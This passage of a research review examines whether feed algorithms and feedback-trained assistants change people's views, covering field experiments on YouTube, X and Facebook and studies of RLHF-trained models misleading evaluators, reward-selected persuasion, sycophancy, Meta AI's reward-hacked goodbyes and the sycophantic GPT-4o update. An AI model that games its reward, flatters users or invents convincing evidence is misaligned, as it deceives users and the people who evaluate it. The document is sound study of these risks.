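Moderates who started with a conservative video ended up with different opinions from those who started with a liberal one, and the estimated differences were two to three times the smallest effect of slanted lists that the experiments could reliably detect. The slanted lists may have had little effect because they changed little of what people watched. Over four choices, a shift of 6 to 12 percentage points replaces about a quarter to half of one video per person. The study is therefore better evidence that people's choices limit a recommender's influence than that the videos have no influence.

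### Switching algorithms off and on

Longer experiments have changed the feeds people use every day. For *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues moved consenting Facebook and Instagram users from the usual algorithmic feed to a chronological one for three months during the 2020 US election. These users spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political and more untrustworthy content on both, and less uncivil content on Facebook.

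Switching users to a chronological feed had no detectable effect on polarization or political attitudes. Garcia (2023) writes in *Influence of Facebook algorithms on political polarization tested* that this study and three related ones show the limits of trying to reduce polarization by changing feeds. But a chronological feed changes many things at once, and seeing less incivility could have offset the effect of seeing more untrustworthy content.

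Switching an algorithm off may also fail to undo what it has already done. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, tested this in the summer of 2023 with 4,965 active X users in the United States. At the start, 3,759 of them were using the algorithmic feed and 1,206 the chronological one. The team randomly assigned each person to one of the two feeds for about seven weeks, then compared those who switched with those who stayed. The table gives the effects in standard deviations:

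| Outcome | Switching the algorithm on | Switching it off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Belief that investigating Trump is unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 |
| All policy and news attitudes combined | +0.12 | +0.02 |
| Partisanship and hostility between parties | 0.00 | 0.00 |

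Every effect in the first column except the last is statistically significant, and none in the second column is. An effect of 0.12 standard deviations would move someone from the median to about the 55th percentile. People who switched to the algorithm were 7.4 percentage points less likely to view Ukraine's president Volodymyr Zelensky positively.

The algorithm showed more conservative posts than the chronological feed (17.1% of posts compared with 14.6%) and far fewer from news organizations (11.3% compared with 26.7%). People who switched to it also began to follow different accounts. Of those who switched, 11.7% followed a conservative account, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. People who switched the algorithm off kept following the same accounts, so they continued to see those accounts' posts. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that this also helps explain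 why the Facebook and Instagram experiment found no effect on attitudes.

Imprecise estimates alone don't explain the difference between switching on and switching off. A rough calculation from the published figures puts the combined effect of switching off between −0.03 and 0.06, which rules out a full reversal of the 0.12. But the people who started on the chronological feed had chosen it, and they may differ from other users in ways that affect how they react to an algorithm. The team adjusted for age, education and similar characteristics but could not adjust for personality.

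It is also unclear how much of this is preference shift. Someone who follows a new account may have acquired a new taste or found a source that suits an old one. The effect also lasts partly because the person still follows those accounts, which would keep supplying the same content even if the person's tastes had not changed.

### Moving hostile posts up and down

The feed experiments described so far changed the whole ranking. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) changed the ranking of only one kind of post on X. A language model identified political posts that expressed at least four of eight attitudes, including hostility toward the other party and support for undemocratic practices. A browser extension then moved these posts down in some people's feeds and added more of them to other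 people's feeds.

The experiment ran for ten days in the summer of 2024 with 1,256 Democrats and Republicans, and the team changed their feeds only in the last seven days. Participants then rated how warmly they felt toward supporters of the other party on a scale from 0 to 100. Warmth rose by 2.11 points among people who saw fewer hostile posts (95% interval 0.15 to 4.06) and fell by 2.48 points among those who saw more (95% interval 0.17 to 4.79). Northeastern University reports the same effects, rounded to 2 points each way, for the version that *Science* published in 2025.

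Piccardi and colleagues compare the changes to about three years of the long-term rise in hostility between the parties. This gives a sense of scale, but the final survey took place only a day after the experiment ended, so the study doesn't show whether a week with a different feed has a lasting effect.

The two treatments also differed greatly in strength. One cut exposure to hostile posts by 91%, or about 15 of the roughly 17 that people normally saw each day. The other raised it by only 23%, or about four posts a day. The similar effects may mean that a few additional hostile posts produce most of the effect, but the intervals are too wide to tell.

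While they were using X, people who saw fewer hostile posts rated their anger about 5 points lower on a 100-point scale, and those who saw more rated it about 5 points higher. In the final survey, which asked about the previous week on a different scale, neither group's emotions differed significantly from those of its control group.

The effects on engagement matter more for recommender training, since a policy can learn to change users only if the change brings reward. The treatments had no statistically significant effect on time spent, visits, likes or reposts. Hostile political posts also got no more engagement than moderate political ones. So hostility could change without a clear gain in engagement for a recommender to learn from. This evidence is limited because the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. Among people shown more hostile posts, the repost rate was 1.07%,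 compared with 0.52% in the control group, and even this difference was not significant.

### Small averages and large effects on a few

The average effect can be near zero even when a minority is strongly affected. Suppose that slanted recommendations move 2% of people by 0.5, half the length of the scale used by Liu and colleagues, and leave everyone else unchanged. The average shift would be 0.01, half the smallest shift that their most sensitive experiment could reliably detect. In the assistant experiments, 2% was also the smallest share of gameable users that a chatbot learned to target.

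Larger samples help only slowly, because detecting an effect half as large takes about four times as many people. *Algorithmic recommendations have limited effects on polarization* (Liu, Baum and colleagues, 2023), an earlier write-up of the YouTube experiments, acknowledges that academic experiments can't feasibly detect very small effects. Testing for differences between groups is harder still. On X, the shift in attitudes seemed to come from Republicans and independents, with Democrats largely unaffected, but the sample was too small to test this reliably.

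The people of most concern may also be too rare to study by random sampling. Hosseinmardi and colleagues drew from a set of viewing histories in which only 1.12% belonged to heavy consumers of far-right videos. At that rate, a random sample of 1,200 people would contain about 13 of them. The team deliberately included many more of these histories, but researchers running a survey experiment can do the same only if they can find such people and persuade them to take part.

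In *YouTube’s extremist rabbit holes are deep but narrow*, Paul reports that researchers who studied YouTube warned that even slight amplification can do damage across the site's many users and over time. If recommendations radicalized one in every 10,000 of the roughly 247 million Americans who regularly use the site, that would be nearly 25,000 people, and none of these experiments would detect it. But this calculation shows only that such an effect could exist, because the same reasoning applies to any harm too rare to measure.

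### What weeks can show about years

Whether small effects add up over years depends on how quickly they fade. Suppose each session with a slanted recommender shifts an opinion by 0.005, too little for any of the YouTube experiments to detect. If nothing fades, 100 sessions shift it by 0.5. If half of the accumulated shift fades before the next session, the total never exceeds 0.01. A single-session experiment can't distinguish these cases, and the seven-week experiment on X only partly can, because the team measured attitudes at the end of the period and not again months later.

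The treatments also differ from what a trained policy might do. Liu and colleagues used a fixed ratio of videos and Piccardi and colleagues used a fixed rule about hostile posts, so neither treatment searched for the sequence that would change a particular person most. X, Facebook and Instagram use algorithms that favor engaging content, but these experiments don't show that the algorithms had learned to change users' preferences in order to gain more engagement later. A policy that had learned to do this might have larger effects. On the other hand, large platforms have used engagement-favoring algorithms for years. If big changes in political attitudes were easy to cause and profitable, the move from chronological to algorithmic feeds on X would have had a good chance of producing a shift larger than 0.12 standard deviations.

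Political attitudes are also a demanding test because, as Gauthier and colleagues note, partisanship and hostility toward the other party rarely change over short periods. What people watched, how long they stayed and whom they followed changed more readily. Liu and colleagues cite another experiment, with more than 2,000 frequent YouTube users, in which prompting people toward balanced news changed what they watched but had no detectable effect on their attitudes. The outcomes that changed most are also the most relevant to a recommender's training, because it is rewarded for what people watch. These experiments did not measure whether feeds change tastes in music, shopping or entertainment, where people may have weaker commitments than in politics.

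### Which rules of preference change remain plausible

The evidence weakens the assumption that showing people the other side reliably makes them more extreme. In the YouTube experiments, people with balanced lists saw more opposing videos than those with slanted lists but did not end up with more extreme opinions. Piccardi and colleagues also cite field experiments in which more content from the other party reduced polarization in one case and increased it in another. The tone of a post may matter more than which side it comes from, and a simulator whose articles differ only in their political side can't represent differences in tone.

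This evidence doesn't settle whether the polarizing strategy in Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation could increase a recommender's total clicks. In the simulation, even a very small lasting rise in later clicks was enough for the strategy to succeed, and none of the field experiments measured the effect of one article on later clicks precisely enough to detect a rise that small.

The evidence also counts against simulated users who quickly adopt whatever fills their feed, at least for established political views. It is less clear whether the evidence counts against the simulation by Carroll and colleagues, in which preferences drift toward what the feed contains, because a step in that simulation has no set length in real time. Its users could represent people who change in an hour or over ten years. Designers would need to specify the length of a step before anyone could test such a drift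 rule against field data.

Completely fixed preferences are also a poor assumption over several weeks, since one of the X experiments changed policy views and the other changed feelings toward the opposing party. A single rate of forgetting also seems inadequate, because the effects on emotions had disappeared by the final survey, while people kept following the same accounts after they switched the algorithm off. A more realistic simulator would give moods, opinions and followed accounts separate rates of change.

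The experiments do not test another important assumption of Carroll and colleagues' simulation, that some preferences make people more profitable to serve. To test this on people, a platform could randomly assign some users to a policy trained for long-term engagement and others to one trained for immediate clicks. After several months, it could give both groups the same feed and compare what they choose and how much they use it.

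## Experiments on people with persuasive, misleading and sycophantic assistants

An assistant can change what someone believes or plans to do within a single conversation, so researchers can test its influence on people more quickly than a recommender's. For training on approval to lead to harm in use, optimization must produce manipulative behavior, the behavior must change what people believe or do, and people must reward it, for example with a good rating or by coming back. Williams and colleagues showed in simulation that optimization can produce such behavior, but they used language models in place of the people being influenced and giving the ratings.

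Experiments with people have tested all three links, but rarely together. In most of them, researchers told the assistant to persuade or flatter rather than training it to. These experiments can show how the behavior affects people, but not whether training would produce it.

### Wrong answers that pass inspection

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports the experiment that comes closest to testing all three links with one model. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a standard way to train assistants, with rewards from a reward model fitted to people's judgments. If people overlook certain errors, the reward model will probably fail to penalize them, and training can favor outputs that only look right.

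In the question-answering task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The team hired 35 experienced readers online as evaluators and gave them three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the programming task, a model wrote solutions to difficult coding problems. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could write and run their own tests. The evaluators earned more for correct judgments.

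The programming reward was in effect a simple hand-written simulator of a human evaluator. The team had too few human judgments to train a reward model, so they first observed their evaluators, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. During training, the team therefore gave a program a reward of 1 if it passed the problem's two simplest tests, out of an average of 34, and 0 otherwise. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with the evaluators' verdicts, almost as high as the 0.63 between evaluators.

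Training barely improved the correctness of the outputs, but it made people approve of them more often and judge them less accurately:

| Task and source of the reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, human judgments of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general preferences of chatbot users | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
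| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

An error rate of 58.5% is worse than guessing between two possible answers. The error rate also rose much more than approval did. If the model's correctness had not changed, these figures would mean that the evaluators accepted more wrong answers and also rejected more right ones. By the same calculation, almost all the additional approval in programming went to wrong programs.

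The trained question-answering model invented more convincing evidence, including statistics, and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read, so the students relied more on their own tests, which its wrong programs often passed. In one example, the trained model's program passed 26.8% of the full test set, compared with 58.3% for the original model's, yet it passed every test the student wrote. The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so a lack of effort doesn't explain their mistakes.

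When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded models for actual correctness, the models became more accurate, and their remaining errors misled people far less often. The problem therefore came from the reward rather than from reinforcement learning itself. The programming result also shows that the simulated evaluator had a weakness that real people share. The team had based the evaluator on a habit they observed in people, and programs that satisfied it also misled people.

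This early result comes from small models with 7 billion parameters. Only ten people judged the programs, and the rise in their error rates was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049). Wen and colleagues describe the misleading behavior as unintended by developers, but this is less convincing for programming, where the reward was explicitly based on only two easy tests.

It is also unclear how much of the effect came from misleading tactics. Before training, the question-answering model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which made its errors easy to spot. Training that only made its arguments coherent would also have led people to accept more wrong answers. In that case, the evaluators would be just as misled, but a developer could not remove the cause without also making the model's correct arguments worse.

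The results apply to hurried evaluators, who had only three minutes to check an answer against a passage of about 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The people who established the correct answers had no time limit. Many users who rate an assistant's replies are probably at least as hurried as the evaluators, and nobody pays them for accuracy.

### Selecting replies that change minds

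Wen and colleagues measured whether people judged an answer correctly. Political questions often have no correct answer, so researchers studying political persuasion measure how far a conversation moves someone's opinion. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) measured this in 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom. Participants talked with one of 19 language models, each instructed to argue for a position on one of 707 political issues. They rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100, and the team compared their ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

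The team tried two ways of optimizing a model for persuasion. In one, they fine-tuned it to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations. In the other, they used 56,283 conversations to train a reward model that predicted how much a reply would change a person's opinion. At each turn, the language model wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the program sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This reward model is a learned simulator of one human response, the change in opinion. The team then tested the selected replies on new participants, so the experiment also tested whether optimizing against the simulator transferred to people.

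Selection transferred and imitation did not. The table shows both effects for open models from Meta's Llama family, along with the difference between two versions of GPT-4o that OpenAI had trained differently:

| Change | Effect on persuasion | Effect on share of accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating persuasive conversations | +0.26 points (not significant) | +4.89 points |
| Selecting replies with the reward model | +2.32 points | −2.22 points |
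| GPT-4o of March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.50 points | −12.53 points |

When replies were selected for persuasiveness, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters shifted opinions by about 9 points instead of 6, which made it at least as persuasive as the much larger GPT-4o of August 2024. Selection added only 0.63 points on average for commercial models. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models write more uniform replies, which leaves less to choose from.

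These results support two of the links. Optimization made the replies more persuasive, and the replies changed people's opinions. The experiment did not train on whether people liked the conversation, so it is weaker evidence that users would reward persuasion. Selecting from 12 replies is a mild form of optimization because it leaves the language model unchanged. Reinforcement learning on the same reward might persuade people more, or it might find replies that the reward model scores too highly and people ignore.

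The models' persuasiveness seems to have depended more on how many claims they made than on their loss of accuracy. Each additional claim was associated with a further shift of 0.30 points in opinion. When the team told a large Llama model to use fabricated information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. Inaccuracy may therefore be a by-product of making many claims. The reward model predicted only changes in opinion, so it did not penalize a false claim that worked as well as a true one.

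Giving the models information about participants added only 0.43 points to the persuasive effect on average. This information was a participant's initial opinion and reasons or, in some versions, demographic and political details. The result seems reassuring about targeted persuasion, although a small average can hide a large effect on a few people.

### AI against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) later showed how strong the effect of persuasive conversation can be by having AI systems compete with people at changing strangers' opinions. The team prompted the systems to persuade with information but did not train them for the task, so the experiments test whether this behavior changes people's opinions but not whether optimization produces it.

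AI changed opinions by 8.2 points more than ordinary online workers did, 5.6 points more than the best performers in a persuasion tournament, and 4.6 points more than elite competitive debaters. The debaters chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours, and could win up to £1,000. Coaching them with transcripts of their own conversations and examples of what the AI would have said did not significantly improve their results.

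The debaters caught up only when the team limited the AI to roughly their message length and speed. The AI normally wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, whereas the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. Under the limits, the AI did no better than the coached debaters (estimated difference 0.0 points, 95% interval −1.7 to 1.6) and made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of about 37. A simulated user may respond quite differently to so many claims than a person would, because a language model doesn't get tired of reading or run out of time to check them.

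The participants were poor at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up. Participants' feeling that they had learned a lot was also associated as strongly with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones. If an assistant were trained on ratings of how informative it is, those ratings would do little to favor true claims over false ones.

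The effect also extended to donations in another experiment, where each participant talked with an AI system or a professional canvasser and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers came from a fundraising firm that had worked for the charity. Compared with a control conversation, the AI raised donations by 21.3 pence per person and the canvassers by 6.6 pence. But the canvassers had to type, and fundraising is usually done face to face or by phone.

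Most of the effects did not last. The team contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the political conversations. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the fundraising conversations, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation. In the 2025 experiments, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. The two studies used different models and issues, but together they suggest that most of a single conversation's effect fades within a year. However, people talk to assistants repeatedly, and neither study tested whether the effects of repeated conversations add up.

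### Advice that takes the user's side

Unlike a persuasive assistant, which argues for a position someone else has chosen, a sycophantic assistant supports the position the user already holds, so it is more likely to earn good ratings. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examines how this support affects people and how they rate it.

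They first measured how often 11 widely used models take the user's side. They used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, all from writers the community had judged to be in the wrong. The models sided with the writer in 51% of cases on average. So these models already behave this way, although the measurement doesn't show what caused it.

The experiments included 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being the writer of such a post and read a reply that either defended or criticized what they had done. In a third, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI model over eight exchanges. Afterwards, they rated how far they had been in the right and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologizing. The table gives the difference between the sycophantic and the critical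 replies, on scales from 1 to 7:

| Experiment | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, with style of reply varied | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, with stated source varied | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Own conflict, live conversation | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The effects were smallest for real conflicts, perhaps because people know more about them and already have opinions. In the imagined conflicts, telling participants that a reply came from an AI instead of a person made them trust it less but did not significantly weaken its effect on their judgment. A warmer, more human style did not significantly change that effect either.

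People in Cheng and colleagues' study also preferred the replies that took their side. In the live conversations, those who talked with the sycophantic model rated its replies 9% higher in quality and were 13% more willing to use it again for similar questions. Their trust in its ability and moral character was 8% to 9% higher. A developer might use reactions like these as a reward, which would favor sycophantic replies.

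The preference seems to be widespread. Cheng and colleagues found no personal trait that significantly changed it. If affirmation raises the average rating, an assistant can score higher by affirming everyone. It doesn't need to pick out a gameable minority of users, which Williams and colleagues' therapy chatbot did. This makes mild sycophancy easier to learn than targeted manipulation. But most people might not reward an assistant for encouraging them to relapse into gambling.

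The main weakness of the live-conversation experiment in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025, preprint) is that it compared two extremes. The sycophantic model had instructions to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other model had instructions to treat them as unreasonable, unjustified and morally unacceptable. The experiment therefore shows that people prefer an assistant that always approves to one that always condemns. It doesn't show how either would compare with one that listens and then disagrees tactfully, and it can't separate the effect of approval from that of condemnation. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral baseline, and explain that people often took neutral replies as approval.

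Nobody established who was at fault in the real conflicts. The team deliberately asked about ambiguous situations, so some participants may have had nothing to apologize for. The evidence of harm is stronger in the imagined conflicts, where the Reddit community had judged the writer to be wrong. What people say about their willingness to apologize or to use a model again may also differ from what they later do.

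### Counting manipulative tactics

Researchers who train assistants on simulated users usually judge the result by reading the transcripts or having another language model read them. Williams and colleagues measured most of the harmful behavior this way, and so did El and Zou. This method finds manipulative behavior, but it provides evidence about harm to people only if the behavior in the transcripts predicts what happens to them.

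Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind examined that assumption in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026). Across nine studies, 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India considered a public policy, an investment or a nutritional supplement. About a third of them read cards that favored one option. The rest talked with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of promoting one option. The researchers told the model to use particular manipulative tactics in half of these conversations, and in the other half gave it only the goal and an instruction not to deceive the participant.

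The team measured whether people changed their beliefs and whether they were willing to act, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus. In the policy conversations, a language model checked every reply for eight tactics, including appeals to guilt or fear, false promises and false urgency. It found at least one of them in 30.3% of replies when the instructions called for such tactics and in 8.8% when they did not.

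In the policy conversations, the two versions of the assistant did not differ significantly in their effects on people, although the version with manipulative instructions gave manipulative replies more than three times as often. On investments, that version more often strengthened the view a participant already leaned toward, but it was not significantly better at changing people's minds or getting them to stake money. On supplements, it changed more people's minds than the other version did. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that the frequency of manipulative behavior does not consistently predict its success.

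Both versions outperformed the cards on several measures, but manipulation may not be the reason. In the 2025 political experiments, a conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a static message by the same model. Comparing the two versions is therefore more informative, though imperfect, because only one was instructed not to deceive. A difference that is not statistically significant may also be real but too small to detect.

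A tactic can be effective even if conversations that use it more succeed less often. Suppose an assistant mainly pressures people who resist its first arguments. Those people are harder to persuade, so the conversations with the most pressure may succeed least often, even if the pressure helps a little each time. To measure a tactic's effect, researchers need to assign it at random rather than rely on transcripts in which the assistant chose when to use it.

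When Akbulut and colleagues generated artificial policy dialogues, the assistant used manipulative tactics more often than it did with people. They suggest that simulated participants behave differently in conversation. A count of tactics in simulated transcripts may therefore overstate how often an assistant would use them with people. Even an accurate count would be a poor guide to how many people the assistant would sway.

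A low count can be misleading too. An invented statistic may not fall under any of the eight tactics, yet the experiments on political persuasion suggest that people often accept false claims without noticing that they are false. A developer who checked only for guilt, fear and urgency could conclude that a persuasive but inaccurate assistant was safe.

Transcripts are still good evidence of what an assistant said and what it attempted. If an assistant says that a flight is booked when it isn't, the statement is false however the user responds. Akbulut and colleagues also argue that an attempt to bypass someone's reasoning is harmful in itself, even if it fails. Williams and colleagues' transcripts thus support the claim that their assistants learned to deceive, but only experiments with people can show how many users would believe the assistants and what those users would do as a result.

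### Ratings given after the consequences

*RLHS* (2025) proposes reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation to deal with ratings that people give too early. Evaluators see a simulated outcome of the conversation before they give feedback. In the example of the false flight confirmation, the traveler would learn that there is no ticket before rating the assistant, and would probably give a thumbs-down instead of a thumbs-up.

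The paper reports simulations of three consulting tasks and experiments with people. In both, training on hindsight feedback made the assistant serve its users significantly better than training on immediate feedback did, and user satisfaction remained high. Changing when people give feedback changed what training produced, which is evidence about the link between optimization and behavior. The result also fits Wen and colleagues' finding that models trained on correctness misled people less, but simulated hindsight can be used without a set of correct answers.

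However, the method relies on an additional simulator, and an error in that simulator can make the feedback worse instead of better. In Williams and colleagues' advice setting, simulated users who took a risk, such as skipping their medication, had a good experience. If evaluators saw that outcome before giving feedback, they would have even more reason to reward the harmful advice. *RLHS* notes that situations with several stages may need simulated outcomes that adapt to the context and to the user's actions.

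Hindsight is also less useful when the assistant has changed the standard by which people judge the outcome. Someone can see that a ticket is missing whatever the assistant told them. But if an assistant has convinced a man that he was right in a quarrel and his friend then stops calling, he may blame the friend and still rate the advice highly. Carroll and colleagues found the same problem with judging influence by a person's final preferences.

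### Combining the links

None of these experiments repeats Williams and colleagues' training with real users in place of simulated ones. Each step of the argument has some support from experiments on people, but those experiments studied different behaviors, so together they do not test the whole argument. The persuaders in the political experiments argued with large numbers of claims, while Cheng and colleagues' model approved of whatever the user had done. Evidence that many claims can persuade people does not show that people would reward a chatbot for encouraging an addiction.

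Wen and colleagues followed one behavior from training to its effect on people, but their evaluators had no personal stake in which answer was right and earned more for judging correctly. A user who hopes to hear that an expensive purchase is sensible has a reason to accept a bad argument and gets no bonus for rejecting it. Real users might therefore be easier to mislead than these evaluators. But they also know their own circumstances, which may help them recognize some false or harmful advice.

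Researchers could run a direct test without exposing anyone to dangerous advice. They could train assistants on simulated customers in the booking task, then have people make mock bookings with those assistants and with the original one. To test whether people reward false confirmations, the researchers could continue training on the participants' ratings and see whether false confirmations become more or less common. Therapy conversations would be much harder to test this way, because telling participants afterwards that the advice was bad might not undo its effects.

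## Deployed assistants optimized on real users' feedback

Several companies have adjusted assistants based on their own users' reactions. This is closer to the training in Williams and colleagues' simulations than any experiment with recruited participants is. In those simulations, assistants learned to flatter users, target users whose feedback could be gamed, and make false claims about bookings. The companies changed other things at the same time and mostly measured what mattered to their products, so their reports are good evidence that some behaviors appeared but weak evidence that others did not.

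### Longer conversations on Chai

An early case is Chai, an app whose chatbots play friends, mentors and fictional characters. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) used GPT-J, a long-outdated model with 6 billion parameters. They inferred approval from behavior, counting a reply as engaging if the user kept talking or did not press the button for a different reply.

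A small reward model learned to predict these reactions from past chats. In the live app, the chatbot wrote four replies to each message, and the program sent the one the reward model scored highest. The chatbot did not change. Hackenburg and colleagues later used the same kind of selection to make political arguments more persuasive.

In a test lasting 30 days, Irvine and colleagues gave separate groups of new users a chatbot with one of three reward models, or with none. The table gives the changes relative to the chatbot without a reward model:

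| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user does not ask for another reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

These changes are relative, so if 10% of users would normally have been active on day 30, a 30.3% increase would bring the share to about 13%.

In other tests, conversations grew by up to 70%, and the paper's abstract attributes the gain in retention to this growth. The table doesn't support such a simple link, because the reward model that lengthened conversations most did the least for retention. People may return more often to a chatbot that annoys them less, even if they talk longer with another.

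Irvine and colleagues wanted an entertaining chatbot and did not measure harm. They did not check whether people stayed for better stories, for flattery or because the chatbot made it hard to leave. The reward model scored each reply based partly on the recent conversation, so it could have favored different replies for different kinds of user, but the researchers did not check whether it did.

### Hearts and goodbyes at Meta

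Meta used a more explicit sign of approval, the heart that users of its assistant, Meta AI, can add to a reply. They do so for about one message in 1,000. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) chose this signal partly because new users who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to be active in the second week.

They trained a reward model on a million conversations to predict whether a reply would receive a heart. This is a learned simulator of a single user reaction. They then trained a Llama model with 70 billion parameters to raise the predicted number of hearts, while two other reward models scored its helpfulness and safety. Finally, they randomly assigned users to one of three versions, each of which answered at least a million messages:

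| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on predicted hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Change in hearts from real users | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |

Gains in the simulated reaction carried over fairly well to real users. The average predicted chance of a heart rose by 18% in the moderate version and 33% in the aggressive one, not far above the real increases. But the moderate version's real increase is uncertain, because its p-value of 0.034 was calculated as if every message were independent, and one person may have sent many of them.

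The goodbyes are a clear case of reward hacking. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive a heart, because people often give one as they leave. The reward model learned this association, and the assistant then began to end conversations for no reason. It said goodbye to one user who had just said hello, and the aggressive version sometimes said goodbye in consecutive replies. Both trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

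A user who is already leaving may well reward a goodbye, but an early goodbye is unlikely to please someone who wants to keep talking. If early goodbyes did not please these users, the assistant was exploiting an error in the reward model. This is an inference, because Han and colleagues do not report how many hearts the unnecessary goodbyes received.

Most of the real gain probably came from tone. The trained versions were more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The team did not measure whether the assistant also became more sycophantic, agreeing more often with users who were wrong. They did find that the reward model was poor at telling factual replies from false ones and sometimes penalized justified refusals. Training on it alone would have done little to make the assistant accurate or careful.

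The other two reward models limited the damage but did not prevent it. Han and colleagues write that the gain of up to 28% came "while maintaining helpfulness and safety", but the version with the 28% gain scored noticeably lower on helpfulness than the baseline. They describe the loss as 16%, which means little because such scores have no natural zero. On the usual scale for reward models of this kind, the drop of 0.25 means annotators would prefer the baseline's reply about 56% of the time.

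### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, reached far more people because ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users. The rollout began on April 24, 2025, and finished the next day. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

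By Sunday, April 27, the company had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. That night the company changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

The update combined several changes that OpenAI had developed separately, including new ways of using feedback, memory and more recent data. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company's standard evaluations looked good, and in an A/B test the small number of people who tried the new version seemed to like it. None of the evaluations required for launch measured sycophancy. Some expert testers were concerned about the change in tone and style, and some said the model's behavior felt slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway because users had reacted well, and later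 called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI could observe all of this directly, but it is less certain about the cause. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published a few days before the longer account, said that the update had focused too much on short-term feedback. The longer account is more cautious. Its early assessment is that the changes may each have contributed when combined. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check, and that the ratings probably amplified the shift. It also reports that memory can make sycophancy worse in some cases, but has no evidence that it does so broadly.

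To measure the effect of the ratings, OpenAI would have to train the same model again without them and compare the two. Neither post reports such a comparison, how much weight the ratings had, or any figures for sycophancy before and after the update. The episode is therefore strong evidence that a sycophantic model passed a developer's tests and pleased the users who tried it, but only suggestive evidence that training on thumbs-up ratings made the model sycophantic.

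User approval also affected the outcome in a second, better-documented way. The company released this version because people in the test liked it. Repeatedly choosing releases this way can favor pleasing behavior even without an approval signal in training, much like the selection among programs in Krueger and colleagues' experiments.

Public sycophancy benchmarks had largely failed to detect the behavior that Williams and colleagues' assistants learned. The sycophancy test that OpenAI then promised to add may therefore not be enough if it covers the wrong situations.

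OpenAI also said it would give long-term satisfaction much more weight. This could discourage flattery that people later regret. But Carroll and colleagues' theoretical work suggests that optimizing over a longer horizon can also reward slower forms of influence. Han and colleagues warn that long-term signals such as retention are much harder to predict from individual replies.

### How people rated harmful conversations with Claude

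Anthropic has published the most detailed study of what such behavior looks like in ordinary use. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analyzed 1.5 million conversations with its assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for three ways in which a conversation could leave people less in control of their lives:

| Type | Example of a severe case |
|---|---|
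| Distorted beliefs | The assistant confirms a delusion or presents invented information as fact |
| Distorted value judgments | The user systematically leaves moral judgments to the assistant |
| Distorted actions | The user hands over many decisions in different areas of life |

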